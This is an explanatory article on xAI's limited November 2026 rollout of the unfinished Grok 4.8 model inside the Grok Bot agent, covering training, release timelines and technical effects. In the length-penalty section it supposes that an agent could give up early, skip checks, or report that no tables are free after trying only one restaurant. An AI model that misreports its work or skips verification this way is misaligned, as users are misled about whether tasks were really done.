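# The limited release of Grok 4.8 to Grok Bot users, November 2026

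## What are Grok Bot and Grok 4.8?

Grok 4.8 is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. In November 2026 it was still in training at xAI, the American company behind the Grok chatbot. Grok Bot, also from xAI, is an agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. On 10 November, xAI's founder, Elon Musk, said that the unfinished Grok 4.8 would reach some Grok Bot users later that week, and he described it as a major departure from its predecessor, Grok 4.7.

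Grok Bot, the product, and Grok 4.8, the model, are easy to confuse because they share the Grok name. Grok Bot is an application with tools, stored memories and a computer to work on, and it needs a language model to decide each next step. xAI can replace that model without changing anything on the user's screen. Someone who uses Grok Bot every day could therefore have Grok 4.8 for a week without knowing it, or wrongly believe they have it.

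### The company and its names

xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI are names for the same developer. Musk's rocket company SpaceX announced its purchase of xAI on 2 February 2026. Five months later xAI became SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. On 4 October Musk posted that the AI unit would change its name again, to SpaceXSI. According to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), the post followed President Trump's push for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The company now uses the new name on its website, even in news entries about earlier events, such as a May agreement with the rival developer Anthropic, when the company was still xAI (SpaceXSI, 2026).

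In June SpaceX also agreed to buy Anysphere, the maker of the AI coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion in shares, as reported in The Next Web's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work*. That is why Cursor appears throughout the history of Grok Bot. A Cursor subscription is one way to get the agent, which works on computers in Cursor's cloud, according to Cursor's product guide, *Grok Bot*.

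### What Grok Bot does

Grok Bot has its own computer in the cloud, with a browser, a filesystem and a command line. It can therefore fill in a form, edit a spreadsheet or send an email itself, whereas a chatbot returns text for the user to act on. According to xAI's *Use the computer and apps*, files, sign-ins and browser sessions stay in place from one task to the next, and Grok Bot keeps working while the user's laptop is closed.

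A user can set up several agents, which xAI calls Bots, and give each a name and a job. The Bots can message one another and pass work along. They share one computer, which belongs to the user's account, but each has its own screen. This is convenient because the user can sign in to a website once and every Bot can then use the session. However, every Bot can also access a password file left there for one of them. Different users are strictly separated, with dedicated hardware for each.

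When a service such as Gmail or Google Calendar has a connector, a Bot sends it structured commands. Otherwise, the Bot clicks and types on the website as a person would, which xAI describes as less reliable. The Bot keeps stable preferences, facts about its role and summaries of past work from earlier conversations. For important decisions, Cursor advises users to have the Bot check the current source instead of relying on that memory.

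Grok Bot began as an internal prototype that spread through SpaceXAI's sales, marketing and engineering teams, according to the company's launch post, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026). The public beta opened on 11 August 2026 to subscribers of three plans: SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* put the entry price at $120 a month. By 21 August the company had added SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and every Cursor Teams plan, and its news page lists a further extension to the ordinary SuperGrok and Cursor Pro plans on 26 August. Enterprises got access on 3 September. On 12 October the company introduced a single subscription that bundles Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and the paid tier of X, Musk's social network.

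By mid-November, anyone could use Grok Bot for $30 a month. TMTPost's *Grok Bot大升级，AI同事开始抢活干*, a Chinese report on the release of Grok Bot 1.0 on 12 November (Beijing time), lists this as the cheapest of three tiers; the others cost $100 and $200. Some holders of older Cursor and SuperGrok plans also kept their access. xAI could therefore choose its "some users" from a much larger and more varied group than the one that had tried the product in August.

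### One booking, from request to result

xAI's *Grok Bot*, the overview page of the product's documentation, gives booking a dinner reservation as an example of a task. Suppose a user asks for a table for four near the office on Thursday evening. Two pieces of software share the work. One is the back-end model, the language model that answers the request. The other is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

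The harness receives the message first. It adds standing instructions, stored information about the user (such as the office address) and a list of available tools, then sends everything to the model. The model's first output is usually a request to use a tool, in this case to read Thursday's calendar. The harness runs that request through the Google Calendar connector and returns the result as text. The calendar's access tokens stay on Cursor's servers, and the Bot never receives them.

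The loop now repeats. The model requests a restaurant's booking page, the harness opens it in the browser, and the model picks the date, party size and time. If seven o'clock is full, the model has to choose half past six, try another restaurant or check with the user. At a sign-in page, the harness looks for a login in the product's own password store, then in a connected password manager. If neither has one, it shows the user a secure form. The harness fills in the login without showing it to the Bot. If the site emails a one-time code, the Bot can read it from a connected mailbox. If the Bot can't get past a CAPTCHA, or the bank requires card verification for a deposit, the user takes over the screen, completes that step and hands control back. Once the confirmation appears, the model requests that the harness add the dinner to the calendar and writes the user a short message confirming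 the booking.

The model supplies the judgment, and the harness supplies nearly everything else. Users can sometimes infer the cause of a failure. A table booked for the wrong Thursday is most likely the model's error, while a Bot stuck at an expired login suggests a problem with the harness or the website. But if the Bot books a steakhouse for a vegetarian, the user cannot tell whether the harness failed to supply the stored preference or the model had it and failed to use it.

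The same difficulty applies to improvements, and the timing in November made it worse. Version 1.0 of Grok Bot came out in the week for which Musk had promised Grok 4.8. TMTPost listed more reliable browsing and website logins and lower resource use among its changes, though the company published no figures for these. If a user found the Bot better at booking tables that week, the new harness could have been the reason. The harness also kept changing, and had reached version 1.3.0 by 29 November, according to *xAI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Big Hat Group.

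Users never pick a model in Grok Bot, so they can't tell from a menu which one they are using. The product chooses a model based on the job, according to i-SCOOP's *What is Grok Bot*. That model may not be a Grok model, since Musk said in October that Grok Bot would also use other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*.

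### From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.8

xAI brought out three numbered models between July and September 2026. Grok 4.5, which it trained together with Cursor, came in July. Axios' *Scoop* covered the launch on 8 July, while the company's own news page puts the announcement at 16 July. xAI pitched it as a tool for coding and agent work more than as a consumer chatbot, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August at the same price, with an emphasis on long-running agents. Grok 4.7 arrived on 21 September, and xAI called it its most powerful model for coding and knowledge work.

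The gaps between those releases were five weeks and just under six. When Musk posted about Grok 4.8 on 10 November, seven weeks had passed since Grok 4.7, and the new model still had a stage of training to complete. He attributed the longer wait partly to a rewrite of the software that trains and runs the model.

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The model processes an enormous quantity of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability. The error is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of one in a hundred. By reducing this error over trillions of tokens, the model learns a great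 deal of grammar, fact and reasoning. It can then continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

Engineers instill that habit through supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the pretrained model on sample requests paired with the answers they want. The mathematics is much the same as in pretraining, but the text is a small, selected set. Developers can use an older model to help with this stage. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) describes how xAI used Grok 4.5 to improve the fine-tuning of Grok 4.6, mainly for science and programming.

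In reinforcement learning, the last of the three, the model attempts a task many times without being given an answer to copy. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour those that scored well. In the restaurant booking example, suppose an attempt scores 1 if it books the right table and 0 otherwise. If three attempts in ten succeed, the average score is 0.3. In one common method, each success counts as 0.7 above average and each failure as 0.3 below, and the weights change to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed ones less likely. A model can use this stage to practise long chains of actions, including recovering from its own mistakes, which are the skills an agent product relies on most.

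According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), Musk said on 10 November that Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining and entered reinforcement learning. If that is right and the model reached users the same week, their version had probably undergone only a short period of reinforcement learning, the training that matters most for their tasks. It would also have been a snapshot of a model whose weights were still changing, so two users who tried "Grok 4.8" two weeks apart might have used noticeably different models.

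### What a soft rollout is for

Developers test a model on several kinds of audience before they sell it. In an internal test, the users are employees, who know what they are using and can report faults in detail, but whose work differs from that of most customers. An opt-in beta is for outsiders who choose to join and know that the product is unfinished. Grok Bot started this way in August. At general release, the developer offers the model openly under its own name, with a price and a model ID, which programmers use to select it through the programming interface (API). Real Python, a site for programmers, lists grok-4.5, grok-4.6 and grok-4.7 this way.

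A soft rollout gives an unfinished or newly finished model to some users before general release, and those users may not have asked for it or know they are using it. xAI quietly did this with Grok 4.1 from 1 to 14 November 2025 and collected users' reactions. Tom's Guide's *Grok 4.1 has arrived* reported that users in blind tests preferred the new model to Grok 4.0 about 65% of the time. xAI made the model generally available on 17 November, when users could pick "Grok 4.1" by name from a menu.

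A limited release is useful to a developer because real users bring tasks that no test designer thought of, involving odd calendars, badly built booking sites and requests that leave out important details. The developer can compare users who have the new model with users who still have the old one to see whether tasks finish more often, how many corrections people make, and what each task costs to run. Faults do less damage while only a small share of users have the new model, and the developer can switch those users back within minutes. A preference rate like the 65% for Grok 4.1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because people may prefer the friendlier answer to the more accurate one. Agent tasks give firmer evidence because the developer can check whether a task was completed, such as whether a table was booked.

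The Grok 4.1 exercise was blind, but Musk's post told users who read it that a new model was coming and that it was very different. That expectation can easily make people see differences. xAI could still run a fair comparison from its own records, because it knows which model handled each request. Outsiders would have to wait for a model ID, and Big Hat Group had found none for Grok 4.8 by 29 November.

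## What did Musk promise, and what happened?

On Tuesday 10 November 2026, Musk posted that access to Grok 4.8 would begin later that week. *2.5万亿参数 马斯克再谈Grok 4.8大模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 快科技, went online at 21:36 Beijing time that day, which was Tuesday morning in the United States, so most of the week remained when he posted. EconoTimes covered the post the next day entirely in paraphrase, so "major departure" may be the reporter's phrase rather than Musk's.

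### The statement of 10 November

Musk said that Grok 4.8 had moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning. EconoTimes does not give the date of the switch, so the first testers' version may have had anywhere from a few days to several weeks of reinforcement learning.

He also said that the model's scores on evaluations, the tests a developer uses to track progress, were rising. On its own this is a weak claim, because some scores should rise in any reinforcement learning run that is working. Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*, a German news article of 6 December, points out that Musk gave no values for the scores. According to the same article, Musk said that xAI does not optimise its models for benchmarks. 快科技 put this more strongly in its headline, reporting that he vowed never to cheat on the leaderboards.

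Musk called the model a major departure from Grok 4.7, but said he was not impressed by its current state. Both can be true, because a model can behave very differently from its predecessor without being better, especially with a stage of training still to run. I give more weight to the unflattering remark, because Musk had commercial reasons to praise the model. He had sounded more confident in September. *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), from IT之家, another Chinese technology site, reported that he expected Grok 4.8 to be a clear improvement.

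Musk promised that xAI would begin limited access for Bot users later that week. Schock describes this as a soft rollout to some Bot users. Neither account gives a number of users, a subscription tier, a country or a way to apply. xAI could have kept the promise by switching a handful of accounts to Grok 4.8 on the Sunday evening, and an outsider would have found that very hard to check.

Schock also reports that Musk expected another one to two weeks of polishing after the soft rollout. It is unclear whether Musk wrote this in the same post. EconoTimes' summary covers the software rewrite, the training data, the scores and the rollout, but doesn't mention a polishing period. Schock dates the remark only to mid-November and relies on TestingCatalog, a site that follows unreleased AI products. Musk may have added the estimate in a later reply, or EconoTimes may have left it out.

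### What the promise means in dates

"Later this week" meant by Sunday 15 November, or by Friday 13 November if it referred to the working week. Counting from when access began, the polishing period would have ended between 18 November, if xAI let the first users in on Wednesday 11 November and needed only one week, and 29 November, if it started on the Sunday and took two. A separate post a few days after the 10th could shift those dates slightly, but the period would still have ended by early December.

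Musk promised a period of polishing but did not explicitly promise a release at the end of it. However, developers who give the public an estimate like this usually mean that the model will be ready by then, and Schock treats it as a release window that has now passed.

There are three things to check: whether a test took place at all, whether it began by 15 November, and whether general release followed by about the end of the month. Each needs its own answer, because a test could have begun a week late, or begun on time and run longer than planned.

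### From 11 November to 6 December

The first dated event in the promised week was the release of Grok Bot 1.0. TMTPost reports that it came out in the early morning Beijing time, when it was still Wednesday 11 November in the United States. The new version could look for work unprompted, join team meetings and remember colleagues' working habits. Its launch is not evidence that Grok 4.8 came with it, though it would have been a convenient time to move some users to a new model.

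No known report gives the date when Grok 4.8 first ran in Grok Bot, and no company announcement of a start is known. The earliest dated report of a test under way is in Big Hat Group's newsletter of 29 November. Citing AI Shift News and The Grid Finance, Big Hat Group reported that several variants of Grok 4.8 were in beta testing through Grok Bot. The newsletter covers the week of 23 November and describes the testing as continuing, which suggests that it began before that week. Big Hat Group did not say when the testing began or which users took part.

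A week later Schock also wrote that several variants were apparently in beta under the name "4.8", and that it was unclear which xAI would release widely. This is weak independent confirmation. According to the article itself, AI tools helped to research and write it, and the coverage rests essentially on a single source and Musk's own posts. Big Hat Group's two sources may well go back to the same posts.

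Even so, a test of some kind probably took place. Musk announced one, xAI controls the product and could start the test at will, and later reports describe the test as running. The lack of eyewitness detail is not strong evidence against it. According to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok Bot不再只认自家模型，择优选用Claude等最佳AI* (2026), Musk said on 7 October that Grok Bot itself picks the model for each task, so a user with access might have had Grok 4.8 for one request and another model for the next.

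Whether the test began on time is a different matter. Nothing documents a start by 15 November, and nothing documents a late one.

Schock, citing TestingCatalog, reports that Musk said in early October that most requests to Grok Bot were simple and that an especially fast variant of Grok 4.8 handled them, or would handle them. The German wording allows both readings. If Musk was describing the present, Grok Bot was already using some version of Grok 4.8 a month before the announced release, and the November promise must have concerned a different variant. If he was describing a plan, the remark does not conflict with that promise. The second reading fits better with the post of 10 November, in which access for Bot users was still to come, but settling the question would require Musk's original wording.

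The evidence on general release is much firmer, and shows that it had not happened by 6 December, a week after the latest date that Musk's estimate implies. On 29 November, the last day of the polishing period, Big Hat Group found no price, benchmark result or release date for Grok 4.8. According to Schock, xAI's release notes for developers still had Grok 4.7, dated 21 September, as the newest text model on 6 December, and gave no model ID, price or context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) for Grok 4.8. xAI could hardly have made Grok 4.8 generally available without publishing a model ID.

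General release of Grok 4.1 came 16 days after its quiet test began. On the same schedule, a Grok 4.8 test that started on 15 November would have led to general release on 1 December. But Grok 4.8 was still in training, so a longer test is not surprising.

By then attention had moved to a possible release date of 9 December. A teaser image circulating on X shows a large, pale "9" in its upper right corner, which the person who posted it read as a hint at that date. Schock, who again relies on TestingCatalog, calls this an interpretation and reports no confirmation from the company. The evidence is thin because the 9 could mean many things, including Grok 4.9, a model Musk had already mentioned in September. If the guess is right, general release will come ten days after the end of the polishing period.

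### Musk's earlier dates for Grok models

A delay of that length would be consistent with earlier releases. The table compares the dates Musk gave for recent Grok models with what happened.

| When Musk gave the date | What he said would happen | Date implied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | Release of Grok 4.6 | About 7 August | Released 12 August, five days late |
| 11 August | Release of Grok 4.6 later that week | By 16 August | Released 12 August |
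| Early September | Release of Grok 4.7 in ten days | About 12 September | Released 21 September, nine days late |
| 14 September | Grok 4.8 finishes training and starts reinforcement learning that week | By 20 September | Musk reported reinforcement learning under way on 10 November |
| 10 November | Limited access to Grok 4.8 later that week | By 15 November | Beta test reported by 29 November, start date unknown |
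| November | One to two weeks of polishing for Grok 4.8 | By about 29 November | No general release by 6 December |

Musk clearly met only one date, which he gave a day in advance. *XAI Opens Grok Bot Public Beta With Limited Access* (Hunt, 2026) reported on Tuesday 11 August that Musk had promised a wider rollout of Grok Bot, tied to Grok 4.6, later that week. SiliconANGLE covered the model's release the next day. The November promise was also made on a Tuesday for later in the week, but the August success is weak evidence for a punctual start because it is a single case and Grok 4.6 was ready to ship, while Grok 4.8 was still in training.

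Even Grok 4.6 met only the second of its release dates, the one in the August post. *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away* (Mullick, 2026) reported on 28 July that Musk expected it around 7 August, with Grok 4.7 to follow some weeks later. Grok 4.8 could also seem on time if Musk announces a new date in December and meets it, but it would still be late by his November estimate.

Musk missed a target for Grok 4.7 that he had set ten days ahead. The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* used his remark to estimate a release around 12 September, a month after Grok 4.6. He later said it might need a few more days, apparently because of a fault in its reinforcement learning. xAI released it on 21 September, after a build-up that had lasted since late July, according to BriefTea's *Grok 4.7 lands after two months of Musk teasing*.

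The largest delay was to Grok 4.8 itself. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) reported on the morning of Monday 14 September, Beijing time, that the model would finish training that week and begin reinforcement learning. It was still Sunday in the United States, so "this week" is slightly ambiguous, but 20 September is the latest sensible reading. Eight weeks after that report, Musk again told his followers about the move to reinforcement learning.

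Several explanations are possible. Pretraining may have run far beyond September. It may also have ended on time, with reinforcement learning delayed until the rewritten software was ready, since Musk named the rewrite as one reason for the longer development. Or reinforcement learning may have begun in September, and the November post was an update on a stage already under way. EconoTimes described the move to reinforcement learning as a new phase, which suggests a delay of about seven weeks, but it was paraphrasing, so the last explanation remains possible. 快科技 wrote on 10 November that Grok 4.8 would normally have been out by the end of October. That was apparently the site's own expectation, and there is no sign that Musk named an October date.

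Musk had also made a more general promise in June to release one new model a month. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* described the plan more loosely, as frequent releases in rapid development cycles.

xAI came fairly close at first, with gaps of five and then nearly six weeks between its summer releases. By 6 December, however, 76 days had gone by since Grok 4.7 without a numbered successor, long enough for two more models at the pace Musk had set in June.

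## Which of the announced changes could alter the model's behavior?

Musk blamed the rewritten software for part of the long wait for Grok 4.8. He also said that the model is larger than Grok 4.7 and that its developers heavily revised the fine-tuning data. In November it was still going through reinforcement learning, which can change a model's behavior a great deal. xAI has published no technical account of Grok 4.8, so the likely effects have to be inferred from how such changes generally work and from experiments on other, much smaller models.

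### A larger model

Musk said Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters (adjustable weights), Grok 4.7 has 2.1 trillion and Grok 4.8 has 2.5 trillion. IT之家 reported the Grok 4.8 figure in September. The count rose 40% from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.7 and 19% from Grok 4.7 to Grok 4.8.

The 40% increase in size probably came all at once, with Grok 4.7. According to SiliconANGLE, one of the main improvements in Grok 4.6 came from training the previous model for longer. Grok 4.7 uses a new, larger base model (the model produced by pretraining), according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). Anyone who used both Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 has therefore probably already experienced a bigger change in size than the one from Grok 4.7 to Grok 4.8.

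A larger model can hold more facts and finer patterns. The gain tends to show up in rare material, such as an obscure programming library or a small town's bus timetable. By one widely used estimate, the part of a model's prediction error that depends on size falls roughly with the cube root of the parameter count. A 19% increase in parameters would then cut that part by about 6%, and a 40% increase by about 11%. Few people would notice a 6% reduction when making everyday requests, because Grok 4.7 can already handle most of them.

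The total number of weights is also an imperfect guide to how the model works. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a small component called a router selects only a few blocks of weights, called experts, to process each token. If Grok 4.8 works this way, its total could grow by 19% without changing the computation per token.

### The revised fine-tuning data

EconoTimes reported that xAI extensively revised the supervised fine-tuning dataset, but did not report what xAI added or removed. This change affects the model's tone, format and habits more directly than any other announced change.

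Fine-tuning reduces an error that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the sample answers. Suppose the old dataset had 100 examples of a restaurant booking that needed a deposit, and the assistant asked before paying in 30 of them. A model trained on them would ask about 30% of the time. If the assistant asked in 90 of 100 examples in the revised dataset, the new model would ask about 90% of the time. A user could notice the change on the first booking, even though the model had become no more capable.

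The same goes for bullet points, jokes, apologies and the length of booking confirmations. Reinforcement learning can later weaken or strengthen these habits, so the finished model may not match the dataset exactly.

xAI trained Grok 4.7 to work natively with the Grok Bot harness, and says this training improved the model's conversation and general office work. If the new dataset covers the harness less well, Grok 4.8 could be worse at using Grok Bot's tools than Grok 4.7, even though it is the larger model.

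### Reinforcement learning and the cost of long answers

Answers tend to get longer during reinforcement learning. *Elongation*, an online explainer, gives two causes. When a second model that imitates human preferences scores the answers, it may have learned people's slight preference for longer ones. When a program checks the final answer, a longer chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to get it right.

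Long answers cost money and time, so developers often subtract something for length. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, give the simplest version:

reward = 1 − γ × length, if the answer is correct; otherwise 0.

Here length is the number of tokens, and γ (gamma) sets how strong the penalty is. The invented example below compares a light penalty of 0.00001 per token with a heavy one of 0.00004. Each average reward is the probability of a correct answer multiplied by the reward for that answer.

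| Way of working | Chance of being right | Tokens | Average reward, light penalty | Average reward, heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, quick guess | 30% | 2,000 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Hard task, full solution | 80% | 20,000 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Medium task, no check | 85% | 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Medium task, with a check | 95% | 13,000 | 0.83 | 0.46 |

Training favors the full solution and the check under the light penalty, but under the heavy one it favors guessing and skipping the check, even though both lead to more wrong answers. If the penalty exceeds 0.00005 per token, a correct solution of 20,000 tokens would score below zero, which is worse than a wrong answer.

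This fault reportedly delayed Grok 4.7. On 12 September, Musk said that xAI might have set the length penalty too high, so that the model gave up too early on difficult problems, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克宣布Gork 4.7延迟发布* (2026). IT之家 reported that the model also failed to check its work rigorously. Both reports give the penalty only as a possible cause, but both symptoms would follow from the formula.

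Peng and colleagues tested a linear penalty on DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained with reinforcement learning, and trained it on 2,470 competition problems. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics contest, accuracy fell from 31.1% to 27.5% as answers became 22% shorter. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2% as answers shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224. A heavy penalty can therefore reduce accuracy on easy tasks too, if the model learns to answer them with almost no reasoning.

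Hard tasks are at a further disadvantage when the method scores attempts against their average. Wrong answers count as zero in that average, which lowers the length against which the method judges correct answers. If a fifth of the attempts succeed and the correct ones average 10,000 tokens, the overall average is 2,000, so the method penalizes a 10,000-token correct answer as if it were 8,000 tokens too long.

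Too much reasoning can also lower accuracy. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that, for Qwen3 models, reasoning length mattered mainly on questions the model got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time. On those questions, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct answers and fell when reasoning was much shorter or much longer. If Grok behaves similarly, a badly set penalty would mostly affect tasks of medium difficulty, and someone who tried Grok 4.8 only on very easy or very hard requests could miss the effect.

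*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a uniform penalty on every reasoning step severely reduced results on AIME. One remedy is to weaken the penalty on harder problems. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) does this by setting the penalty's strength for correct answers according to how often the model solves the problem. In the simplest setting, a problem the model solves 10% of the time would carry a tenth of the full penalty.

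xAI seems to have corrected the fault in Grok 4.7 before release. Its announcement describes a model that works longer on difficult tasks and checks its work more carefully, after a longer reinforcement learning run weighted towards problems that take many hours. The company still has reasons to keep answers short. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) advertised an average of 15,954 output tokens per task on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, against 67,020 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

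No known report describes the length penalty in Grok 4.8. If the penalty makes the model skip steps, testers of the unfinished version could encounter the problem before xAI corrected it. The model might report that no tables are free after trying only one restaurant, or confirm a booking without rechecking the calendar.

### The rewrite in C and C++

xAI replaced two pieces of software, JAX and SGLang, with systems in C and C++ for reinforcement learning and inference, according to EconoTimes. Inference means running a model to produce text. JAX is Google's framework for large numerical computations. A programmer describes a model's mathematics in Python, and JAX works out how each weight affects the error and translates the whole calculation into instructions for the chips. SGLang is an inference engine. It loads the weights, groups requests from many users and generates their answers token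 by token.

C and C++ give programmers closer control over memory and hardware. Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026) reported in May that the main goal was speed, and that Musk thought the new training software could be more than ten times as fast as JAX on very large jobs. At the time, he intended it for Grok 5, with an inference system in C to follow. By September he described Grok 4.8 as a product of the new C++ software. No measured speedup for Grok 4.8 is known.

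Faster code alone doesn't change a model's answers, apart from tiny rounding differences, but it lets a developer do more training for the same money. How much more depends on which part of training speeds up. For example, 100 hours of reinforcement learning might consist of 80 hours in which the model generates attempts and 20 in which the training program updates the weights. Making only the updates ten times faster would cut the total to 82 hours. Making both parts ten times faster would cut it to 10, and xAI could run ten times as many attempts on the same budget. The new inference system may therefore matter more for Grok 4.8 than the training software that Musk promoted in May.

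Users could also notice the faster speed. A booking may take dozens of calls to the model, so saving a little time on each adds up, though a faster model wouldn't make slow websites load faster.

### When two programs disagree about the same model

The rewrite could also affect behavior through reinforcement learning, in which an inference engine generates the attempts and a separate training program learns from them. Both load the same weights, so their probabilities for each token should match. But they differ slightly, because computers round their results and the order of the additions affects the rounding.

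For a single token, the gap is the logarithm of the training program's probability minus the logarithm of the inference engine's. Adding the gaps over a whole text and raising e (about 2.718) to that sum gives the ratio of the two programs' probabilities for the text, which is 1 if they agree.

A steady gap of 0.001 per token is a difference of about 0.1 percent, but over 10,000 tokens the gaps add up to 10, and the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Random errors ten times larger do far less harm if they are independent and average zero, because they mostly cancel. With a standard deviation of 0.01 per token, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so the ratio is typically off by a factor of about e in either direction.

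The difference matters because the training program updates the model as if it had generated the attempts itself. When the two programs' probabilities differ, it reinforces or discourages choices that its own version of the model would have made more or less often. Developers can correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its two probabilities. A few extreme ratios can then dominate the result, so developers usually cap the ratios, which introduces some bias.

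Mixture-of-experts models are affected most. A tiny rounding difference can make the router choose another expert, and the two programs' calculations then diverge further. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement in a trained mixture-of-experts model. The factor by which the two programs' odds for a token differed averaged about 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million, with a few tokens accounting for almost all of the disagreement.

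A single token can change how an answer looks. In an example from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the inference engine followed "The problem states" with "that". The training program, using identical weights, gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break.

The same work tested whether such differences can ruin a training run. The researchers built an inference engine called VeXact, whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit, and compared it with vLLM, a standard engine. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with each engine and left everything else the same. The vLLM run improved at first, then declined after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The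 VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534.

These numbers probably overstate what xAI could gain. The researchers deliberately trained without the usual safeguards. In a later test on a smaller model, a careful combination of known corrections came close to VeXact's results. xAI may have used similar corrections with its old software, which apparently supported a long reinforcement learning run for Grok 4.7 without a collapse.

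Mismatch can also arise when the inference engine keeps generating attempts with old weights while the training program moves on, which a developer may allow to save time. xAI describes "highly asynchronous training" for Grok 4.5, in which attempts can run for hours as learning continues. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) separated this lag from the rounding error in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the rounding error stayed about the same size throughout training, while the lag grew with every update.

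One experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model solved 8.2% of test attempts before training and 46.5% after training with neither rounding differences nor lag. With a low-precision inference engine, it reached 26.4% without correction and 46.5% with the best correction. When the engine kept its original weights for the whole run, an extreme case of lag, the model fell to 0.2% without correction and reached only 32.0% with the best one. Because the lag was so extreme and the model is thousands of times smaller than Grok 4.8, these scores are a poor guide to how large the effect would be at xAI. They do suggest that reducing rounding differences would still leave the problem of lag, which may be worse.

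Faster generation would leave less time for the weights to go stale. Training and inference probabilities would also agree more closely if xAI wrote the two systems to share the same low-level calculations, but two separate C++ programs can disagree just as much as JAX and SGLang did. Exact agreement also requires a fixed order of additions, which is somewhat slower, and the rewrite was reportedly meant to increase speed. It is unknown whether xAI narrowed the mismatch at all.

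### Which differences would users notice?

Of the announced changes, the revised fine-tuning data seems most likely to alter the model's behavior. The revisions were reportedly extensive, and they could produce a new tone, layout or habit of asking permission that is noticeable in the first message. This ranking is inferred from how the changes work, not from findings about Grok 4.8.

Reinforcement learning comes second, though it probably matters more for whether the model completes a task. Users would need to try several demanding tasks to see how well the model persists and checks its work, and an unfinished model could be worse at both than Grok 4.7.

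Size ranks third because a 19% increase should help mainly with rare knowledge. The rewrite ranks last for its effect on the content of answers, since it would improve them only by allowing more or steadier training. If it makes replies much faster, though, users may notice that before any other change.

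## What did users and observers report, and can it be traced to Grok 4.8?

No known first-hand account describes how Grok 4.8 performed in Grok Bot. A useful account would name the user, the date and the task, give some reason to believe that Grok 4.8 handled it, and describe the model's speed, accuracy, persistence and tone. Such posts may exist on X or Reddit, but no known news report cites one. As of 6 December, Schock knew of no independent test results either.

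The notices that a beta test was under way do not describe any user's experience with Grok 4.8. Big Hat Group advised companies not to plan around the model yet.

### What people said about Grok Bot in general

People have written a good deal about Grok Bot, but the accounts that can be dated come from before the promised release. The most detailed is VelvetShark's *grok bot after 67 real jobs*, from about early September. It describes a team of eight Bots, in which one acts as chief operating officer and turns short requests into full briefs for seven specialists. VelvetShark thought the chief operating officer wrote better briefs than a person would, and also liked the Bots' appearance as colored spheres with eyes.

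One of three problems on the first day was that the cloud computer could not log in to X. VelvetShark classed this as a network problem, since all eight Bots shared one machine with a data center's internet address. A better model might not have helped. The praise is also hard to attribute to a particular model, because a change in how the first Bot writes its briefs could improve or worsen the work of the other seven.

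The accounts closest in date to Musk's post of 10 November came before it, in an EconoTimes article of 6 November. One user described how Grok had booked an appointment for the user's son through a browser (15 October), and another described a phone call about dental insurance (4 November).

Some of the best-known opinions of Grok Bot come from people who had not tried it. The Mac developer Michael Tsai collected several in a blog post on 28 September. The technologist Dare Obasanjo wrote that people he took seriously were praising Grok Bot, but that he would not use it on principle. Tsai himself did not trust xAI with his data and had been too busy to do much with agents. These remarks are evidence of the product's reputation in September, when the newest Grok model it could have used was 4.7.

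### Which models did Grok Bot use?

Routing means choosing a back-end model for each request. Grok Bot had apparently been using a Claude model for at least a month by the time of Musk's October remarks, which made the use of Claude sound like a future plan.

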